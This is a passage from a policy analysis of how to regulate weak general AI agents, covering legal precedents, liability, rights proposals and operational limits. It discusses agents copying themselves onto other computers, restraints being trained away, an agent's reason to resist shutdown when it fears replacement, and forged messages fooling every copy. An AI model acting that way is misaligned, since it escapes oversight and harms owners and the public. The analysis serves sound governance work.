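Aguirre sees a case for extending this argument even to AI as capable as human experts, since very smart people are also "more-or-less manageable", though he doubts that AI would stay at that level. He adds in a note that getting people to behave is even harder than aligning AI. If so, since societies haven't made everyone good, they must manage people largely through outside pressure. If the comparison with people works for expert-level AI, it should work more easily for weaker agents.

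Nobody ever judged people safe enough to permit, which weakens the comparison. People already existed, and they have a right to liberty that a product lacks. Where governments can choose what to allow, they don't treat lower ability as a reason for leniency. A ten-year-old has general abilities and acts autonomously, but because she is less skilled than an adult, she may not drive, buy a gun or sign most contracts, and her parents have to supervise her. Adults need licences to fly aircraft or practise medicine. Applied to agents, this precedent supports giving the less competent ones less access rather than fewer rules.

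### What keeps people manageable

The comparison also depends on whether the things that restrain people would restrain agents.

| What restrains a person | An agent by default | Can design or law rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|
| One body | Can run on many machines at once | Yes for hosted agents, by limiting copies, but not once the weights are public |
| Slow reproduction | An operator can start another copy in seconds | Yes for hosted agents, but not once the weights are public |
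| Need for sleep and income | Works around the clock for cents an hour, which somebody else pays | Yes, through limits on speed and spending, wherever someone enforces them |
| Traceable identity | Has none, or can change it | Mostly, by registering each agent to an owner, though criminals won't register |
| Fear of punishment | Has no money or freedom that it minds losing | Doubtful for the agent, but the law can threaten its owner |
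| Reputation | Can start again under a new name | Partly, through the reputation of its owner or developer |
| Moral upbringing | Training gives it habits such as refusing some requests | Partly, but anyone with the weights can train the habits away |
| Differences between individuals | Copies share their weights, and so many of their faults | Only partly, since models from different makers also share errors |

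People have bodies, which limit how much harm they can do in a day and allow the police to arrest them. Someone who wants a thousand accomplices has to recruit them, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. A company that hosts an agent can recreate these limits because it controls the machines the agent runs on.

The need for sleep and income matters even to people who never break the law, because many institutions work only while using them takes effort. Aguirre asks what would happen to the courts if lawsuits were nearly free to file. Suppose someone has a 1 per cent chance of winning a $500 claim. The claim is worth $5 on average, which doesn't justify an afternoon of paperwork but does justify a few cents of an agent's time. If a hundred thousand people told their assistants to file such claims, a small court would collapse, even though no agent had done anything that a person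 may not do. A $20 filing fee would make these claims not worth filing again, but it would also burden poor people with good claims.

Punishment works differently because it depends on what the offender values. Suppose a thief can gain G, gets caught with probability p, and then loses something worth L to him. The theft is a bad bet if

p × L > G

To deter a $10,000 theft when the thief has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, the punishment has to feel worse than losing $50,000, as prison does for most people. Fines and prison would not deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom, however often it was caught. A court can still deter the agent's owner, who does have something to lose, provided that there is an owner and that the owner could have prevented the harm.

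Most people wouldn't rob a neighbour even if they were sure to get away with it. Training gives models similar restraints, such as refusing to explain how to mix a poison. Aguirre doubts that these restraints go deep. He compares AI with high-functioning psychopaths, who know what others consider right and wrong but don't care, and can act as if they did. A weak agent would probably be bad at keeping up the act. The larger problem is that anyone who has its weights can train its restraints away, which nobody can do to a person's conscience.

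Differences between individuals protect the public because they make it more likely that someone will refuse to take part in a crime and expose it. Suppose a minister orders 100 officials to falsify an election count, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and telling a journalist. The chance that nobody talks is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the minister instead gives the order to 100 copies of one agent, which has the same 5 per cent chance but whose copies all react alike, the chance that nobody talks is 95 per cent. Falsifying a count may take only clerical skill, so a ceiling on capability wouldn't prevent this, but keeping some people in the posts where refusal matters probably would.

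Customers and governments may not insist on substitutes for the missing restraints before they accept agents. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni once predicted that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way of making them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that this hasn't happened and that companies have deployed agents anyway.

### Hobbes on the strength of the weak

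In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a reason to doubt that individual weakness makes even people safe. He argued that people are so nearly equal by nature that the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". He thought their minds were even more equal than their bodies, because prudence is only experience, which everyone gains at the same rate from the same activities.

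Hobbes concluded that this equality makes people dangerous to one another. Since everyone can hope to win, two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has a reason to strike before the other does. Without a government, the result is a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes counted as war any period when people know that others are willing to fight and have no assurance that they won't, even if no one is fighting.

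In Hobbes's account, a "common power" keeps the peace because it is strong enough to hold everybody in awe. People accept it because they fear death, want a comfortable life and hope to earn one by working. Even under this power, he pointed out, they lock their doors at night and their chests at home, although they know that the law and its officers will punish anyone who harms them.

Agents can use both of Hobbes's ways for the weak to defeat the strong, acting in secret and joining with others. An agent that has an employee's login, and whose logs nobody reads, can do harm in secret without being especially clever. Many copies can also act together. Hobbes added in a later chapter that the number of people needed for security depends on the enemy they face, and that even a great number cannot protect themselves if each follows his own wishes and opinions. Copies of one model that start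 with the same instructions have this problem less than crowds of people do, although groups of weak agents still coordinate badly on many tasks.

Hobbes's remedy, a government strong enough to keep people in fear of punishment, applies less well to AI agents. An agent has no built-in fear of death or wish for comfort, so a government can deter its owner but perhaps not the agent itself. Locks work as well on agents as on people, because withholding a password restrains an agent whatever its motives are.

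Hobbes's argument has a limit that favours the lenient rule. Killing the strongest man in a country is much easier than defeating its government, and Hobbes's solution works only because the state is far stronger than any subject. A weak agent might therefore harm particular people, as murderers do, without threatening society as a whole. This gives some reassurance about losing control of civilization, but little about harm to individuals.

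One could also object that people often live peacefully without a stronger power to keep them in check. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein cite research by Robert Ellickson, who argued that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes through informal norms and reputation, with little help from the law. But this works best among people who deal with one another repeatedly. Salib and Goldstein argue that formal rules become vital as dealings spread to strangers, and agents on the internet deal mostly with strangers.

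### Employees, companies and animals

An employee is a closer precedent than people in general, because an employee works for somebody else. Agency law covers anyone, such as a broker or a sales representative, who acts on behalf of another party, called the principal, and under its control. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) examines how well this law fits AI. He finds that principals control their agents through incentives, monitoring and punishment for disloyalty, all methods that people developed for other people.

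A commission motivates a sales representative who wants money, but an AI agent won't want money unless someone gives it that desire. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that doing so would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to solve. Punishments raise the same difficulty. A developer could perhaps train an agent to value its freedom so that the threat of losing it would deter the agent, but it would then have a reason to resist being switched off.

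However, Kolt also notes that incentives often address the wrong problem. A dishonest executive can do the job but chooses to enrich himself, whereas an AI agent often fails because it is incompetent. For example, a customer-service agent may misstate a company's policy because it has never seen that kind of question. This makes the employee a better precedent for weak agents than for strong ones. Employers manage a willing but incompetent trainee by assigning simple tasks, checking the work, setting a low spending limit and dismissing the trainee if nothing improves. None of these measures depends on the trainee's motives. But checking the work is harder with an agent, because a supervisor can read the twenty letters a trainee writes in a day but cannot read twenty thousand from an agent.

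Agency law also limits delegation. A human agent generally may not appoint another agent to do the work unless the principal consents, or an emergency makes it necessary to act and impossible to ask. A similar rule could require an AI office assistant to get its owner's consent before it starts or hires other agents. Kolt warns that agency law leaves some questions open, such as whether the second agent must report to the human owner or only to the agent that appointed it.

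Companies show that societies can live with artificial actors whose aims differ from everyone else's. They own property, make contracts and sue, and many are more powerful than any individual. But Aguirre observes that pursuing profit leads them to seek political influence over regulators, become secretive, and undermine research that shows the harm they do. The people inside companies are largely what restrains them. Comparing companies with AI in *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues explain that the law regulates a company by regulating the people through whom it acts. A director can be imprisoned, and a clerk can report wrongdoing to the newspapers. If agents replace most of the staff, fewer people are left to punish or to report wrongdoing, so companies are a poor guide to how agents would behave without people around them.

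Animals are autonomous and fall far short of human skill. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an animal cannot violate the law; modern law holds its owner responsible instead. Under traditional common law, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for any injury it causes, but a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous. Many places now have stricter rules for dogs. Aguirre's liability plan would in effect treat expert-level agents like tigers and weak ones like dogs.

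The dog rule suits a weak office assistant fairly well, but it would need two changes. First, a court could treat the first serious accident, such as one copy of an agent paying a fraudster, as a warning about every copy with the same weights and a similar scaffold, and hold the developer strictly liable for the next accident, whichever copy causes it. The developer learns something about all those copies from the accident, whereas a dog's owner learns only about that dog from a bite. Second, the owner's duty to restrain an agent should grow with the agent's access, because an agent with a bank login can cause losses on another continent, while a dog can hurt only those who come near it.

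### Controls that nobody could use on people

People have restraints that agents lack, but owners can also restrain agents in ways that would be impossible or plainly unjust with people. Kolt points out that developers can design agents to keep detailed records of everything they do, which arguably makes an agent's actions easier to follow than an employee's. An owner can also read all of an agent's messages, stop it on suspicion alone and keep it stopped for a month during an investigation, which would be false imprisonment if done to a clerk.

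Agents are also easier to test than people. An assessor can show a copy of an agent a thousand versions of a forged invoice, wiping its memory each time, to see how it responds. An employer can't do that with a job applicant. If the agent fails, its developer can retrain it and run the same test again.

A developer can read every weight in a model, but Aguirre writes that people are hardly better at understanding how such networks work inside than at discerning someone's thoughts by examining a brain. Developers mostly have to rely on what the agent did and what it wrote while doing it. Retraining can also create new faults, so each retrained version needs another test.

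Subjecting agents to constant surveillance and detention without cause may also be morally wrong. Doing this to people is wrong because they suffer from it. Salib and Goldstein say the welfare of AI systems may eventually matter morally, though they stress how hard it is to know whether an AI has any welfare or what would be good for it. As long as weak agents probably can't suffer, this objection has little force.

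If a responsible company hosts an agent and uses the controls that work on software, those controls probably make up for most of what the human precedent lacks. But if someone runs published weights at home and keeps no logs, the agent has neither those controls nor the restraints that work on people.

### Legal duties for agents

If existing law addresses only people, lawmakers could extend it to agents. O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as people's, and requiring developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. An agent would still be loyal to its owner, but only within the law. They call agents that would break the law for their owners "AI henchmen", and they worry most about governments using them, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits afterwards. Under their proposal, all agents would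 refuse to help the minister who wants to falsify an election.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a response to O'Keefe and colleagues, explains that their proposal builds on how the law treats human agents. Someone who acts for a principal must still obey the law and is answerable for breaking it, so that principals can't profit by having others do their illegal work. O'Keefe and colleagues also think developers no longer need to translate each law into code, an obstacle earlier scholars took for granted. The leading models can read statutes in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability, and in hard cases an agent could consult a lawyer.

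O'Keefe and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer as competently as a human expert. They say that today's brittle agents are not their main concern, though they expect laws to need a less demanding definition. The idea does not require expertise, and an assistant that refuses to forge a signature is useful at any level of skill. But a weak agent will misread statutes more often and may forget a rule halfway through a task. If it judges legality correctly 99 times in 100, an owner who gives it 1,000 tasks a month will see about ten errors a month, including some refusals of legal work.

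*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises two objections that apply even to an agent that reads the law perfectly. First, lawmakers wrote existing laws for people, and some actions that are harmless when a person takes them become harmful at an agent's speed and scale. The flood of small court claims is an example, since every claim in it could be legal. Second, much of the law depends on intent. Fraud requires deliberate deception, so an agent that gives a customer false information by mistake has probably not committed it. A duty to obey fraud law therefore wouldn't cover the accidents that weak agents are most likely to have. Legislators would have to write new duties that don't depend on intent.

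In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the historian Michael Bess makes a more basic objection to building rules into machines. He argues that a machine is either constrained or truly autonomous, and that a truly autonomous, intelligent machine will sooner or later get around its failsafes and revise the moral code its makers gave it. Bess is writing about human-level machines with wills of their own. His dilemma is weaker for an office assistant, which can work without asking at every step even if it can't rewrite its own values. People are autonomous too, and most of them obey most laws. Weak agents seem more likely to break a rule because they forget it, or because someone tricks or retrains them, than because they have reasoned their way out of it.

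### Rights that give agents something to lose

Salib and Goldstein think legal duties alone would do little to deter a capable agent. An agent is currently its developer's property. If its goals match the developer's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would match them by 80 per cent, the developer has a strong reason to switch it off. An agent that expects this has almost nothing more to lose by breaking the law. It has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it can. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither attacked.

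A promise not to switch the agent off doesn't solve the problem, because it benefits one side at the other's expense. People would be tempted to break it as AI changed, and the agent would know that. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, which companies already have. People could then, for example, give an agent computing time in return for a cure for a disease. Each trade leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of many more makes peace worth more to both sides than winning a conflict. The agent would also have something to lose, so a court could fine it for a small offence or bar it from some kinds of business for a larger one.

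Salib and Goldstein would give AI some human rights, but not the right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private, since each of these could upset the balance of power or leave people unable to judge it. They would also attach duties to the rights, such as reporting to regulators how the system uses its computing power.

Salib and Goldstein's own analysis implies that rights would do little to make weak agents safer. In one example, a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 per cent (half of 80) from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. An agent with only a 1 per cent chance of winning can expect just 0.8 per cent, so it has almost no reason to start a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that granting rights to systems that people can easily control would not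 change the risk of catastrophe much.

However, they don't count a system as easy to control if it needs only some money to become a serious threat, because it could try to get money even if it had no rights, by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet. Being below expert level is therefore not enough to put an agent in their harmless category.

Copying also weakens rights as a deterrent. Suppose each copy of an agent owns $100 and has a chance to steal $10,000. Even if the police catch every thief, a court can take only the $100 and whatever stolen money it recovers. The court could fine all the copies, but most of them work for other owners and have done nothing wrong. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights might no longer give AI systems a reason for peace if they could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves. Denying agents the right to reproduce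 doesn't fully solve this, because operators will run thousands of copies for ordinary business reasons.

Property rights could also help a stray agent survive, because an agent that could legally own money could pay its running costs without borrowing anyone's identity. A legal account does leave a record of transactions, and a judge can freeze it. But for weak agents, lawmakers can get both benefits by requiring that every account an agent uses belong to a person or company.

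## What rules have been proposed for such agents, and which risks does each address?

Aguirre's scheme would permit a weak general agent once its developer has registered it and shown that its risks are acceptable. Other proposals judge an agent by how much control people give up to it, whether it acts at all, or whether it has particular abilities, such as escaping onto other computers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would focus mainly on protecting whatever an agent might damage.

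### A limit on autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risk to people rises with the control they give up. They sort systems into five levels:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
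| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it has started |

Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers not build fully autonomous agents, the last of their five levels of autonomy. At the first four levels, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, which can cause security breaches that its developers never foresaw. The researchers weighed the claimed benefits and risks of agents for 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They found that more autonomy brought both benefits and risks for efficiency, but mainly added risk for safety, security and privacy. They saw no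 clear benefit in full autonomy.

Their study analyzes products and earlier research, so it doesn't measure how fast the risk grows from one level to the next. Their rule also leaves out skill. It would forbid a clumsy agent that writes its own code but allow a brilliant one with a fixed set of tools, which is roughly the opposite of what Aguirre's rule does.

The line guards against some dangers. The Darwin Gödel Machine doubled a fairly weak agent's performance by letting it rewrite its own software, and an agent without that freedom could not have done this. But the theft from the wholesaler required only ordinary office tools, which a multi-step agent can have. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it.

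The rule would also affect many ordinary products, since programming agents routinely write and run code. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", so the rule might still allow an agent confined to a sealed test environment. Its protection would then depend on how reliably that environment contains the agent.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error. Someone who only clicks "approve" on an agent's requests has no second source of information to check against, and would probably have missed the error.

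### Systems that don't act

In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, and his colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI". It would develop explanations of the data it sees and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals and take no actions. People could use it for research, or to supervise agents by asking how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

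This proposal addresses the danger from agents far more capable than people, which a weak office assistant doesn't pose. Its second use is still relevant to such an assistant, because a passive system can supervise a weak agent as well as a strong one.

A rule that requires passive systems also has to cover the software around the model, because that software, called a scaffold, can turn a question-answering system into an agent.

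### Prohibited abilities

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The campaign group behind it sets out rules for a national regulator in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Below that threshold they would need no training licence, but four prohibitions would still apply:

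- No AI may surpass human intelligence at general tasks.
- No AI may lack a safety case showing that it won't use its dangerous capabilities.
- No AI may be able to escape its environment, or reach outside systems to a degree that the regulator considers unsafe, even with permission.
- No AI may improve or develop other AI systems.

The regulator could cancel an offender's licences, delete its systems and even seek criminal penalties.

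A weak agent can break all of ControlAI's prohibitions except the first, which is the only one about general skill. The proposal therefore covers several dangers that a skill ceiling misses. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be illegal even though its best agent failed half of its tasks. The rule would also apply to small developers who fall below every computation threshold.

The word "able" makes this rule hard to apply. The smaller of the two Qwen models that Palisade Research tested copied itself to poorly protected computers in a third of attempts when people told it to. Read literally, the rule would make it illegal to publish such a model, although its weights are already public and nobody can recall them. What a model is able to do also depends on its scaffold, which the model's developer may not have built.

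The rule on outside systems is just as hard to apply, because an office assistant needs access to them to be useful. The regulator would have to decide how much access is too much for each product, so the prohibition would require case-by-case judgement much like that in Aguirre's safety cases.

### Protecting what an agent could damage

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that danger comes more from power, meaning the ability to change the world, than from intelligence. They accept that capabilities will keep increasing, but want to stop capable systems from acquiring too much power.

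Many of their methods come from ordinary engineering. An agent should have only the access its task needs. A circuit breaker should stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit, and people should be able to reverse its actions. They are sceptical of making a person approve every action, because the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses business to a less careful competitor.

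They also doubt that a model can prevent its own misuse. Someone planning email fraud may ask a model only to summarise public profiles and write a persuasive message. Neither request is harmful alone, and the model has no access to what the fraudster's software does with the results. Mail filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. This argument is especially strong for weak agents, because a skill ceiling does less to prevent fraud than to prevent most other harms.

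Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for powerful models and limits on fine-tuning. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is widespread, that training costs keep falling, and that restrictions leave more people dependent on a few models with the same flaws. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm occurs, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on publishing weak models would do at least the first two. Limiting the access a company gives its own agents would restrict the party responsible, so it should be easier to justify by their criteria.

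Their case has two weaknesses here. First, they expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. The wholesaler did this, but then replaced the model that had earned the good record. Second, they classify an agent that escapes and copies itself as a case of catastrophic misalignment, which they consider by far the most speculative risk. Later tests with planted security flaws have made the copying less speculative, but they have not done the same for the catastrophe.

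Resilience also depends on many people doing their part, since a policy doesn't protect a hospital's patients if the hospital never carries it out. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have neglected resilience and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

A comparison of self-driving cars and social media suggests where companies will police themselves. The safer makers of self-driving cars have mostly done better, and one company fell behind partly because it lost its licence. Social media companies faced less pressure, because it is hard to prove which harm came from which feed. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the harm is easy to trace, and its maker will probably fix the problem. If a thousand agents slightly raise prices or flood a court with claims, the harm is harder to trace, so their makers will probably face less pressure to fix it.

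### What people would lose without weak agents

Aguirre writes in Keep The Future Human that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of expert-level autonomous AI. But he counts general systems at human level among the tools people would keep, so his estimate doesn't show that we would also lose little by giving up weak agents.

Agents have many possible uses. Kolt mentions negotiating a health insurance plan and interviewing customers for feedback. Mitchell and colleagues add help for people with disabilities, such as guiding a blind person on busy stairs. The rapid growth in public tools for agents shows that people are building for such uses.

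It is less clear how much of this activity produces a benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in 2026 with the journalist Derek Thompson that AI had not yet changed the American economy much. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures cover all AI, not just agents, and they can't show what growth would have been without it. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies need time to build products and reorganise work, so the benefits may be late rather than small.

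Weak agents have another problem, which is that people have to check them. Suppose a task takes a person t minutes, checking the agent's work takes c minutes, and repairing a failure takes f. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average time saved is

t − c − (1 − p) × f

If a task takes ten minutes by hand, checking the agent's work takes three and repairing a failure takes fifteen, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time saves 5.5 minutes on average. At 73 per cent it saves about three minutes, and at 50 per cent it loses half a minute. These figures assume that the check finds every failure. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to trust a system's mistakes when it is usually right.

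If a person has to check the result anyway, a passive system that drafts the letter and leaves the user to send it saves almost as much time as an agent would. Refusing weak agents would therefore make little difference in many offices. It would matter most where the work has to happen while nobody is there, or where the user can't easily do the last step alone, as with the blind person on the stairs.

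### Conditions on how agents run

A government could permit weak agents and restrict how companies run them. Much recent legislation on advanced AI doesn't cover such agents, because it applies to very large models. Examples include California's SB 53, the EU's rules on systemic risk, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Rules about particular uses can cover weak agents too. Illinois, for example, has prohibited AI therapy since August 2025, regardless of how capable the chatbot is.

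**Limits on the number of copies** of an agent would slow repeated attempts and reduce the harm from errors the copies share. The company that hosts the model is best placed to enforce a limit because it receives every request. Some hosts already have limits, such as DeepSeek's on simultaneous requests, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act set no such limit.

An operator could evade a limit by spreading its copies over several accounts or running published weights. Hardware controls would be of limited help here. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list. This caps the size of a connected cluster, but thousands of separate assistants can run without one.

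**Limits on how fast an agent can act** reduce the harm it does before anyone responds. Banks, mail services and other recipients can enforce these limits without knowing which model is acting, so they are also useful against agents that run on published weights. The limits fail if an operator splits its actions across many accounts, or if they are so tight that customers demand exemptions.

EU regulations on automated trading already require a system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The rule applies however clever the program is. No general equivalent covers office agents, though lawmakers could start by covering those that make payments or send messages in bulk.

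**A ban on self-replication.** In a note to the same chapter, Aguirre suggests forbidding self-replicating and evolving systems, and ControlAI would ban unauthorised replication. A ban would deter companies and hobbyists from releasing these agents on purpose and give hosts a clear reason to shut them down. It could do little about a copy that has already escaped, because there may be nobody left to punish.

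The ban on self-copying would need a careful definition, because ordinary agents start helper copies all the time and a cloud service adds copies when demand rises. A workable test might be whether an accountable person authorised each copy and can stop it. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the systemic risks, but the Act doesn't prohibit them.

A **register of agents** would link each agent to someone responsible for it. Banks and websites could enforce registration by refusing agents without a valid entry, as banks already refuse customers who won't identify themselves. Criminals would use stolen or rented identities, so the register would work best for tracing accidents caused by legitimate companies' agents.

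It is also unclear what the register should count. *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability, points out that agents can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several running instances built on more than one model. Registering the responsible person or company avoids most of this problem, because they stay the same when the copies change. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register certain high-risk systems and to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI, but neither duty identifies a particular running agent.

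**Permissions that lapse when the model changes** prevent a stronger successor from using its predecessor's access. The services that issue the permissions would have to enforce this condition, and it fails when the owner hides the change or staff renew every permission without checking. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act don't contain it, but a bank could add it to its terms for customers who connect an agent to an account without waiting for a law.

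Reassessing an agent after it is modified would catch capabilities it has gained since its original test. ControlAI proposes a licence for applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability. This reduces paperwork, but someone has to judge whether a new scaffold adds significant capability before deciding whether to assess it. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzles show how wrong that judgement could be.

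California requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The EU's test for modified models is based on computation, so it would not cover a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. Companies that make the most capable models can sign the EU's Code of Practice, but neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

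**Liability with insurance.** Liability gives a company a reason to look for problems that no regulator has thought of, but that incentive is limited by what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 million sells an assistant with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a shared fault that costs its customers $1 billion. The customers' expected loss is $1 million a year. The developer can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

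Compulsory insurance for the full amount would raise the cost to at least $1 million a year, and insurers could charge less to developers with better safeguards. However, all the claims would arrive at once, so insurers might refuse to offer policies or might exclude such claims in the small print. Small developers might then be unable to sell agents.

Two laws passed in 2024 and 2025 strengthen liability for weak agents. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software sold from 9 December 2026, and it does not exempt weak agents. But it compensates only individuals, for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a business whose agent paid a fraudster would need to rely on other law. Neither law requires insurance.

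Aguirre would also let a judge halt a dangerous activity before anyone is harmed, which liability alone does not allow. He has in mind systems that endanger the public, but a court could use the same power against a weak agent that keeps repeating an error.

### Fifty thousand assistants

Suppose a firm rents a general assistant to 50,000 small businesses, one copy each. The assistant is about as capable as GPT-4, but its model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. It reads mail, uses a browser and pays bills, and nobody approves each step.

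| Position | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Permitted if it uses only prepared tools | Whether it can write and run new code |
| Bengio and colleagues | Better as an adviser that leaves the acting to people | Whether the software around it can act |
| ControlAI | No training licence needed, but the prohibitions apply | Its safety case, and whether its access to the web is too broad |
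| Narayanan and Kapoor | Permitted | How well the firm, the banks and the customers limit the damage |
| Aguirre | Permitted after registration, a safety case, audits and approval | Whether its risk of major harm stays within the authorised level |

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if a single agent controlled almost every consumer device, one fault could destroy data everywhere. They would have some reservations about a single agent serving fifty thousand businesses, which poses the same problem on a much smaller scale. They usually recommend encouraging more competitors.

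Now suppose that each copy may pay ten bills a day of up to $2,000 each, and that an update makes every copy pay whatever any message demands. If criminals notice at once, the worst possible loss on the first day is

50,000 × 10 × $2,000 = $1 billion

This calculation doesn't include the assistant's skill or its ability to write code. If the firm sends the update to 500 customers first and waits a day, the worst loss falls to $10 million. If it also limits each copy to $2,000 a day in total, the worst loss falls to $1 million.

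A trial with a few customers wouldn't help if the trouble came from outside, such as a forged message that fooled every copy of the assistant on the same morning. The lower daily limit would cap the loss at $100 million. The banks could reduce it further by stopping a sudden burst of payments to unfamiliar accounts. But the payments would come from 50,000 customers at many banks, and each customer's payments might look normal. The banks could connect them only if every payment showed which firm's assistant had made it.
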